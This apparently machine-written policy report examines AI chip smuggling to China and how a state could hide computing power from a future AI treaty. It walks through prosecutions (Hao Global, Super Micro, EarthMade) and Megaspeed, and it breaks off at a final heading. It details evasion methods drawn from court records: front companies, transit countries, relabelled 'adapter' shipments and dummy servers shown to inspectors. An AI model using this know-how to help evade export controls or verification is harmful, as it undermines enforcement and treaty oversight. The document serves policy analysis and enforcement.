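# Smuggling and black-market purchase of AI chips for a covert program

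## AI chips, export controls and what a covert program would buy

AI chip smuggling is the movement of advanced processors to buyers or countries that export rules bar from receiving them. China is the main destination. The United States has restricted sales of the most capable AI chips there since October 2022, but Chinese buyers have still obtained large numbers through front companies, third countries, server makers and cloud firms. If governments ever sign an agreement limiting AI development, a state that means to cheat will need computing power hidden from the other parties. The smuggling of the past four years is the closest thing to a test of how a state might get that computing power.

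### The chips and how to count them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, introduced its H100 in 2022. One H100 performs up to about 989 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training.

That is very little compared with what a leading model needs. The largest training runs now exceed 10²⁶ operations. Chips in a big cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so 40% of peak speed is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take one H100 about 8,000 years, and finishing it in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s. Meta used about 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that took a little over a third as much computation.

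Buyers at this scale rarely handle single chips. Nvidia's standard format puts eight on one board, which a server maker builds into a machine that weighs more than 100 kilograms and draws about ten kilowatts. The newer Blackwell generation also comes as a liquid-cooled rack of 72 chips weighing more than a tonne. Smugglers therefore usually move whole servers, and whoever receives a few thousand of them needs a building with the electricity and cooling to run them.

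Chips of different generations vary widely in computing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one H100. A simple way to convert is to compare chips by total processing performance (TPP), a US government measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, performs 2,250 trillion operations a second at the same precision, for a TPP of 36,000, so it is worth about 2.3 H100e. A thousand B200s would be worth about 2,300 H100e and fill 125 eight-chip servers.

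| Chip | TPP (approx.) | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | 1.0 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | 2.3 |

The unit is crude. It counts an H200 the same as an H100, although the H200's faster memory makes it noticeably better at running finished models. Some analysts also put the B200 closer to 2.5. These differences in conversion alone can make two estimates of the same chips differ by a tenth.

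Buyers in China pay smugglers for American AI chips even though China makes its own. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives three reasons: American chips perform better than the ones legally available in China, exist in larger quantities, and have more mature software.

### From the factory to the user

Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe several routes from Nvidia to a customer. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, and the rest buy through distributors and resellers. The few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, seldom sell to the final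 customer. They sell to a great many resellers, mostly small and scattered around the world. The final customer may be a company that uses the chips itself or a cloud company that rents them out. Some of these cloud companies are neoclouds, newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules on who may receive the chips. Its rules require nearly every firm in the supply chain to make checks, starting with the factory. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a chip factory or packaging firm must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-center chip if its designer lacks approved or authorized status, unless the factory or packaging firm can rebut the presumption. This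 is meant to stop a Chinese designer from ordering AI chips from TSMC under an innocent description.

Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells a chip on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert it. Diversion means moving a chip from its declared buyer or place to one that the rules forbid. Knowledge has a fairly broad meaning here. A seller must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs, which BIS calls red flags, and may not protect itself by avoiding the information. Still, in practice each firm looks hard at its own customers and much less hard at the companies they sell to.

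US export law also applies to foreign resellers, because the chips remain under US jurisdiction after they leave the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can fine resellers on its own authority. A criminal case requires a Justice Department indictment and then extradition, and tracing a chip through a foreign company's records may be impractical without help from that company's home country. A cloud company that receives chips under a licence for exports to China has to screen the customers who use them remotely.

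Exporters file the details of each shipment electronically before it leaves, so BIS can look up quantities and declared recipients. These filings show what companies have shipped over time, but not what a given data center holds today. BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require companies to keep inventory logs, but data centers in its "validated end user" program must report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald judge that document checks alone would stop only opponents of low to moderate sophistication, because people can forge papers and hide owners behind layers of companies. They also doubt that the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for BIS in fiscal 2027 would close the agency's resource gap.

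### The controls since 2022

In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for chips sold to China that exceeded both a threshold for processing performance and one for the speed of the chip's links to other chips. The H100 and its predecessor, the A100, exceeded both. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links and nearly the same processing speed. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) put recent orders for permitted chips from China's technology giants at $5 billion and found active underground markets for the restricted ones.

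In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with thresholds for processing performance and for performance per unit of silicon area, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries to make diversion harder. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's TPP but faster memory.

US policy reversed several times over the next two years. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide tiered licensing system, but by May the Trump administration had said it would not enforce it. In April 2025 the government halted sales of the H20 by requiring a licence, then told Nvidia about three months later that it could resume them, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further, announcing that Nvidia could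 sell the H200, and AMD its MI325X, to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January 2026. Until then BIS had reviewed applications for such chips under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it started from a refusal. The new rule substitutes case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X fits just under both ceilings, while the B200 is over both. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

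- sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity from them;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from the shipment before it leaves;
- the recipient will screen its customers to keep forbidden parties from using the chips remotely.

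The application must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

The easier review covers only exports from the United States. According to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), re-exports to China, exports from other countries and transfers within China still face a presumption of denial. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States, where it incurs a 25% tariff and the laboratory can test it, before it may be exported to China.

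### What a company may sell to China now

As of early December 2026, a company may sell an H200-class chip to a Chinese buyer if BIS grants it a licence. BIS would almost certainly refuse a licence for a Blackwell chip. A BIS spokesperson confirmed on 20 November that the January rule still applies, according to the Associated Press report *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million H200 and MI325X chips requested for companies with Chinese ties, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

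Deliveries lagged behind approvals. In July the head of BIS told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first substantial deliveries came in August, but by then Beijing was also restricting imports. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese companies had to keep most of their American-licensed allowance outside the mainland. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. She added, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping them.

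Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carried Kress's remarks, also reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission. That count is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion figure, which would come to $4,000 per chip, because an H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia had not booked most of those chips as sales to China in that quarter, or the count is too high.

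Congress may soon tighten export controls on AI chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that leaders of both chambers have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense act. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Another, the Chip Security Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. As of 4 December, neither was law.

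An ordinary Chinese company can buy a licensed H200 as a decent substitute for a smuggled one. This works poorly for a buyer who needs secrecy, because the licence application discloses to the US government who will receive the chip and who will use it remotely.

### What a covert program needs

A covert program here means an AI project that a state hides from the other parties to an agreement limiting AI development. No such agreement exists yet, so the evidence has to come from commercial smuggling. A commercial smuggler has to evade one government's export rules, and mostly only until the goods cross a border. After that, a buyer in China can run the chips in an ordinary data center, because Chinese authorities do not enforce American export law. A covert program has to hide its chips from treaty partners for as long as it uses them, possibly with foreign inspectors in the country. Being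 discovered in the third year could be as damaging as being discovered in the first. However, a covert program has the state's money and the cooperation of its customs officers.

In a verified supply chain, the opposite of a black market, outsiders record and check who holds each chip and where it is, from manufacture through sale and use. BIS's shipment filings fall far short of that. Even a perfect chain would miss chips that buyers had quietly obtained before it began, unless someone looked for them. Avellar and Grunewald argue that chips smuggled today are hard to track or reclaim, and so would complicate verifying any future agreement.

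Renting chips is a separate problem from smuggling them, because a company in China can use chips in a Malaysian data center over the internet without any hardware crossing a border. Since 19 November 2026, however, BIS has required a licence for chips going to data centers that serve Chinese companies on a large scale. The provider of a rented chip can also cut the customer off or give the customer's records to an investigator, so a state planning to break an agreement has good reason to want the hardware in its own buildings. The question is how much it could get there under export controls like today's, under a rule that chips must prove their location, or under an international registry of every chip.

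The 10²⁶-operation run described above would take about 29,000 H100s or 13,000 B200s (about 1,600 servers) for 100 days. A state might need fewer chips as training methods improve, or several times as many to keep up with the leading companies. 29,000 chips is about 3% of the number that BIS had approved for Chinese-linked buyers by May 2026, so the quantity a covert program would need to hide is small compared with the legal trade.

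## Front companies and transit countries

Most people US prosecutors have charged with smuggling AI chips to China allegedly used much the same method. A small company bought the chips in its own name, told the seller they were for a harmless user, and shipped them through a country to which exports needed no US licence. The best-documented example is Hao Global, a Texas company whose owner has pleaded guilty.

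### Following Hao Global's chips

Alan Hao Hsu ran Hao Global from Missouri City, a Houston suburb. He and the company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export on 10 October 2025, and prosecutors made the pleas public two months later. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. The investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, also led to charges against Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who ran technology companies in New York and Virginia. Both pleaded not guilty, so the details about them here are allegations.

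The purchases began in October 2024, when Hao Global ordered 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million, according to court documents reported by The Wire China. Each board holds eight chips, so the order was for 480 H100s at $22,500 each. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen, but Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the chips were for a user in the United States. A domestic sale needs no export licence, so BIS received no application that it could refuse.

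Lenovo's customer screening should have caught this. At a news conference, US attorney Nicholas Ganjei described Hao Global as "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources" (KEDT, 2025). Checking its accounts might have led Lenovo to ask how it could spend $10.8 million on AI hardware. Lenovo says the customer falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances, and nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part in the scheme. But screening that relies on the buyer's own answers will miss buyers who lie convincingly.

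The source of the money was another warning sign. More than $50 million in wire transfers to Hsu and Hao Global originated in China, some of it sent through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan. On 15 January 2025 a Hong Kong logistics company, Fortune Global, sent Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a second order. Hao Global's bank could see both transfers but presumably did not know that the order was for controlled chips. Lenovo knew what the chips were, but the deposit came from a company in Texas.

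The first 480 chips had already reached Hong Kong with little trouble. In November 2024 a courier company collected them from Lenovo's distribution center in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Accurate export papers should have led US officials to stop the shipment at the border, but Hsu and others falsified the descriptions of the goods and the names of the recipients. Singapore's customs officers had no duty to enforce the US rules on the onward flight to Hong Kong.

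The second order was for 300 baseboards, carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, at $55.6 million. Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the user this time. BIS agents detained the first 32 boards in Atlanta in February 2025. On 14 March, Hao Global was again arranging to collect Nvidia chips from the same supplier's distribution center, according to a BIS special agent's sworn statement against Yuan, Fox's *Criminal Complaint* (2025). Investigators may have had reasons to let the company continue, but losing a shipment did not cut it off from its supplier.

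After Atlanta, the chips took a new route through warehouses around New York. A US logistics firm received the pallets there for a Chinese logistics company, whose orders gave the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets but not their contents. People the Chinese company described as engineers then came to test and repackage the goods. In a New Jersey warehouse, they covered Nvidia's labels with stickers for "SANDKYAN", a brand Fox could find no trace of. Prosecutors allege that Gong, a former IBM engineer whose company did IT work for supermarkets and karaoke businesses, directed the relabelling.

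US export law forbids anyone to store or forward goods knowing that a violation will follow. A freight order that does not describe the freight is an obvious red flag, and the logistics firm's representative had even seen boxes marked "Nvidia". But the firm handled only the domestic leg, and a separate shipping company filed the export papers.

From 12 March to at least 13 May 2025, that shipping company declared a series of exports as "adapter group", "adapter module" or "adapter board". It filed them as needing no licence, left the export-control classification field blank, and gave the destination as an air freight facility near Toronto's airport. The exporter named on the Canadian shipments was a Colorado company, whose address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it. Fox also found a bill of lading for 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group" going to the Hong Kong logistics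 company, and believes the pieces were Nvidia chips.

These filings were in a government database for two months before agents searched for them. The licensing system depends on exporters to describe their goods truthfully. Without a tip or a physical inspection, a few pallets of adapters going to Canada look like a lot of other freight.

Almost no American checks remained once the chips were in Hong Kong. BIS can ask to inspect a buyer in China, but it needs the Chinese government's cooperation. The Wire China identified Fortune Global as the logistics company in the court papers and connected it to Shengda, a Shenzhen company that specializes in data-center logistics. Fortune Global's website was registered with a Shengda email address, and a supplier's regulatory filings described it as a Shengda subsidiary.

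The New York operation ended because someone told agents on 10 May 2025 about pallets of Nvidia chips in the New Jersey warehouse. Two days later, an undercover agent watched the relabelling. BIS removed the goods, which it valued at about $30.3 million and which included 91 H200 baseboards, or 728 chips. The owners thought the undercover agent had stolen the goods and offered $1 million for their return. Yuan allegedly arranged for six people to inspect the boxes before the payment went through.

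When the group learned that BIS had the chips, some members discussed presenting Yuan's company as the real customer. BIS had not previously looked closely at a Colorado company in the chain, which one planning document described as a shell that "cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS".

The Justice Department's $160 million figure for Hao Global includes attempts, so it may overstate how much the company moved, although CyberScoop described the plea agreement as covering that amount in sales to Chinese businesses. Fox puts the company's purchases from its main supplier at $60 million or more. At about $23,000 a chip, $60 million would buy some 2,600 chips, and BIS caught at least the 256 in Atlanta. A program that needed 29,000 H100s would have had to run about eleven companies of this size.

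### The other prosecutions

Four other US cases involve similar buyers. The details in the table are prosecutors' allegations, except for the guilty pleas by Hsu and Hao Global.

| Case | Made public | Goods | Value | Transit countries | Charges and pleas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALX Solutions (California) | August 2025 | AI chips in 21 shipments | Tens of millions of dollars | Singapore, Malaysia | Two people charged |
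| Janford Realtor (Florida) | November 2025 | 400 A100s exported, 50 H200s stopped | $3.89 million in payments from China | Malaysia, Thailand | Four people indicted |
| Hao Global and Operation Gatekeeper (Texas) | December 2025 | H100s and H200s | At least $160 million, including attempts | Singapore, Malaysia, Canada | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
| Server order in a Thai company's name | March 2026 | 750 servers, 600 with controlled chips | About $170 million; the order collapsed | Thailand | Three people charged |
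| EarthMade Computer (California) | October 2026 | Servers with controlled chips | Over $300 million | Malaysia, Singapore | Greg Lui indicted and arrested |

Janford Realtor never took part in a real estate transaction, according to the Department of Justice. Fortune (2025), citing the indictment, reported that Janford's owners and a partner allegedly found customers in China for Nvidia chips, then placed orders through Janford and another American company. An electronics company in Alabama supplied chips. The payment and H200 figures in the table come from *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026).

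ALX Solutions sent its goods to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, but the Department of Justice found no payments from the buyers named on the shipping papers. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China. Agents then searched ALX's office and seized phones containing messages about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia. Officials can learn more from an exporter's bank records than from its customs filings, but they usually see the bank records only after opening an investigation.

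The seller's checks worked in the $170 million case. In October 2023 a man claiming to act for a Thai company ordered the 750 servers from a California hardware company, according to the Department of Justice. Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* recounts that he also signed certifications that the equipment was not for China. Nvidia and Super Micro alerted law enforcement, and by February 2024 the purchase appeared to have fallen through, The Daily Signal reported from the complaint. Nvidia told CRN, for *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, that the buyers had failed its checks and received no chips from it. Nvidia has an interest in presenting the case this way, but the complaint supports its account. A $170 million order from an unfamiliar Thai buyer is also much easier to notice than a $10.8 million order from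 a Texas company.

The EarthMade case is the largest of the five. Greg Lui, who owns EarthMade, a reseller near Los Angeles, allegedly bought servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, using false documents that named permitted users. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally carry servers for others and have little reason to buy them on that scale. In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for $7.6 million and sent them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur.

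In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. If that is right, a state has already used this method to get chips. However, the charges are conspiracy to break the export rules, smuggling and money laundering, and prosecutors can prove all of them without showing that the Chinese government was the buyer.

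The Department of Justice's case against a co-founder of Super Micro and two others involves larger sums. The three allegedly diverted servers from inside a manufacturer's sales organization.

### Why the same countries recur

During most of these schemes, an exporter could send an H100 to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Taiwan without a licence, but not to Hong Kong, where the United States applies the same chip controls as in mainland China. Smugglers therefore tended to leave Hong Kong off the American export papers and use it for the last leg of the route.

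A useful transit country also has a believable reason to import the chips. Malaysia has one of the fastest-growing data-center industries in Asia, much of it in Johor, across the strait from Singapore. Taiwan assembles a large share of the world's AI servers, so Nvidia hardware leaves its ports every day. Thailand's industry is smaller, but in both the $170 million case and Hsu's second order, a Thai name on the paperwork was enough to make the order look ordinary.

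Nvidia billed about 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore in the fiscal year ending in January 2025, but the Singapore government said that physical deliveries to the country accounted for less than 1%. Multinational companies often pay from a Singapore office for hardware that they install elsewhere. The billing figure is therefore weak evidence of diversion, although many people took it as a sign of smuggling on a huge scale. Still, a place where so many companies buy goods for delivery elsewhere is convenient for a front company.

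Singapore and Hong Kong are also free ports, and most cargo changes planes or ships there with little customs examination. Neither has a general duty to enforce US export controls. Hong Kong's government says it implements UN sanctions but not other countries' unilateral measures. Singapore's legal position is similar, but it is less permissive in practice. In February 2025 a minister told parliament that Singapore was not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export rules but would not tolerate companies using deception to get around them.

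Later that month Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The government said the servers were worth about $390 million and had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore's police have also investigated Megaspeed, a cloud company. Fraud charges allow a transit country to act without adopting American law. In Singapore, lying to a supplier is a crime wherever the chips end up. But prosecutors have to prove that somebody deceived the supplier, which would be difficult if the supplier knew the truth.

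Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin, with at least 30 days' notice. This gives Malaysian officials a domestic offense to investigate, but a smuggler who falsely declares servers as adapters when shipping them from the United States can do the same in Malaysia.

Taiwan has brought the largest group of charges. On 24 August 2026, its prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to the AP report on PBS, *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege in the indictment that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips, a newer Blackwell model, entered China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). At eight chips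 per server, those 74 servers would contain about 590 chips.

The US Commerce Department also announced on 16 November 2026 that advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, EconoTimes reports. Smugglers using a false Thai or Malaysian customer would now have to get a licence application approved. That would probably have made the alleged ALX and EarthMade shipments harder. It would have done much less to stop shipments from the New York warehouses, where the declared goods were adapters and the declared destination was Canada. It also would not have affected Hsu's first purchase from Lenovo, which looked like a domestic sale.

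### How the schemes came to light

Investigators learned much of what they knew in the $170 million case from the sellers, and in the New Jersey case from someone who knew about the pallets. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that this person came forward "out of the goodness of their heart". Grunewald favors a bill in Congress that would encourage more people to report export violations, and thinks informants should be able to receive a share of the penalties.

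A cooperating employee also helped agents follow a smaller batch of 85 A100s, worth about $663,000, which sat in the Virginia offices of Yuan's company in May 2025. He sent investigators photographs of the boxes and, later, the Nvidia labels he had removed. Agents tracked the chips to a warehouse in New Jersey, where the packing slip named a company in Germany. After the agents visited, the paperwork changed to show the chips flying to Taiwan. BIS detained them two days before the flight. An official with only the final papers would have seen a shipment of "contactors" going to Taipei.

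In the EarthMade case, a co-conspirator told a Malaysian official that the 27 servers had gone to a buyer in China. Prosecutors have not said whether this disclosure started the investigation. It came after delivery, and Lui was arrested about two years after the last alleged shipment. Detection that late can still lead to a smuggler's punishment, but it does not recover the chips.

Punishment may not deter many people either. The most serious export-control charges carry up to 20 years in prison, but *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in June 2026 for conspiring to export AI chips to China. One sentence is limited evidence, but a front company that buys $10 million of chips at a time can earn a lot in a year, and its customers in China are mostly beyond the reach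 of American courts.

The five cases are also a skewed sample. All of them involved companies or suppliers in the United States, where agents can search offices, seize phones and send someone undercover into a warehouse. A Singaporean company that bought servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer and sold them to a Chinese customer would have been much harder for those agents to investigate. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, found it striking that the Gatekeeper group had operated inside the United States at all, and asked how many more groups like it there were.

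Heim doubts that such schemes could supply the clusters of a hundred thousand chips or more that leading AI companies use, but thinks they could serve research institutions or military users with smaller needs. They are also hard to keep secret because they involve many people, any of whom could call BIS. The group chat that Gong allegedly used to direct the relabelling had 20 to 30 members, and there were also drivers, warehouse staff, freight agents and the six inspectors.

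## Diversion through server makers and cloud companies

The two largest front-company cases, Hao Global and EarthMade, together involve about $460 million of hardware, including failed attempts. US prosecutors allege that a group around a co-founder of Super Micro, one of the biggest builders of AI servers, sent hardware worth more than that to China in about three weeks.

Front companies have trouble buying chips at this scale. Nvidia's chips were scarce for most of the period, and sellers question large orders from unknown firms, as the failed $170 million order showed. Server makers already have the chips, and cloud companies have a legitimate reason to want tens of thousands of them and often a building to put them in. An order that would have looked implausible from Hao Global can therefore pass as ordinary growth from a cloud company, especially if someone inside the server maker vouches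 for the buyer.

Two channels of this kind account for most of the money in the public record: Super Micro's sales to an unnamed company in Southeast Asia, and purchases by Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The evidence is much stronger in the Super Micro case, where one defendant has pleaded guilty. Nobody has publicly shown that any of Megaspeed's chips went to China.

### The Super Micro indictment

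On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed charges against three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro in 1993 and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Super Micro is not a defendant.

The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and that they directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro as if for the company's own use. Prosecutors say Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. Company-1 then had a logistics firm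 repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The servers contained H100s, H200s and B200s, and nobody involved had a licence to send them there.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of American-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. For the rest of the period, they allege "massive quantities" but give no total. News reports often treat the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled. The real amount is presumably between the two figures, and could be close to $2.5 billion, since the defendants allegedly arranged Company-1's purchases for Chinese customers.

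Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious of Company-1 and, as its orders grew, put holds on its shipments and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly helped Company-1's executives control what auditors could see, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to make it seem that Company-1 had enough data-center space for its servers.

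The false leases suggest that someone had asked where a company like this would put so much hardware. Hsu had to guess which lies about his customer would satisfy Lenovo, whereas a member of Super Micro's board allegedly helped Company-1 with its answers.

### The dummy servers

Prosecutors allege that the defendants used thousands of dummies, non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers, to deceive auditors after the real ones had left for China. Super Micro's auditors saw some of the dummies at a warehouse Company-1 had rented in August 2025.

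Some of the same dummies were allegedly used again in December, when the Commerce Department came to do a post-shipment verification, which checks that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded them. Avellar and Grunewald write that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

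It is unclear whether the inspectors believed what they saw. The US Department of Justice describes an "attempt" to pass the inspection. In *A Letter From CEO Charles Liang*, Super Micro's chief executive told investors that the schemes had deceived federal authorities as well as the company's own compliance team. The indictment came three months after the inspection, so if the inspectors were fooled, it was not for long. But the servers from April and May had been gone for about seven months when the inspectors arrived.

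### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it does not establish what Liaw knew or did. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

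Super Micro says it was a victim. In August 2026 its independent directors reported finding no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, and the company said it had dismissed or disciplined staff in sales, technical support and business development. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) gives two reasons for caution. First, a federal grand jury subpoenaed the company in June, so the government's inquiry is still open. Second, an internal review in 2024 examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had tried to get around the controls, even though the alleged scheme was already running. The August finding also covers only current senior managers, and Liaw had left by then.

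The identity of Company-1 is less certain. *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (The Star, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources identify it as OBON, a Bangkok company at the center of Thailand's national AI effort, and say the Chinese technology group Alibaba was one of several final customers. US authorities have not publicly accused either company (Quartz, 2026). Alibaba says it has no business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers, and that it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. If the sources are right about OBON, the buyer had an unusually plausible explanation to give Super Micro's compliance staff, because a national AI program is one of the few things that could explain why a little-known company in Thailand was buying billions of dollars of servers.

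### Megaspeed

Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, founded the neocloud Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia formally approved the company within four days of its creation, and it later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today (2026). CNN found trade records of more than $4 billion in purchases of Nvidia chips and equipment, as quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026).

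Much of this business may have been legal. Until the rule change of November 2026, Chinese companies could often rent chips in foreign data centers without breaking US law, and Megaspeed had a very large customer of this kind. Reuters reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which cover $13.3 billion of contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware. According to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars), two of them are with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. One is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, and the other is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 systems. Both come to about $3.4 million a system, roughly the price of a 72-chip rack.

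Both entries amend an agreement to supply computing power, so Alibaba's subsidiary was apparently renting the machines. Other projects were planned in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Reuters found nothing in the records about hardware reaching China or the identity of the final users. A rental arrangement would be an ordinary reason for a three-year-old company to need so many chips.

The suspicion rests more on chips that nobody could account for. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners, and that Bloomberg found the count was 50,000 too low. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips it had found. It had also told Washington that it had visited eight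 data center operators, and two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware.

A gap like this is weak evidence of smuggling. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers, so its count depends on what they report, and chips can sit in storage for months while a data center waits for power. But 50,000 chips is more than enough for the training run a covert program might want, and a year later the public still has no full account of where they are.

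Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, and that the Commerce Department has since let it send parts and replacement components. Yet Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, a newer Blackwell chip, into Malaysia in November 2025, according to trade records that Bloomberg obtained. They were worth about $787 million. An exception for spare parts seems unlikely to cover that many. The chips may have come from a server maker that already had them in stock or on order, in which case halting Nvidia's own sales would have done little to stop them. One of Megaspeed's suppliers was Aivres, a California server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company that Washington had blacklisted in 2023. Nvidia now says it does not plan to sell to Aivres.

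### The rack in Shanghai

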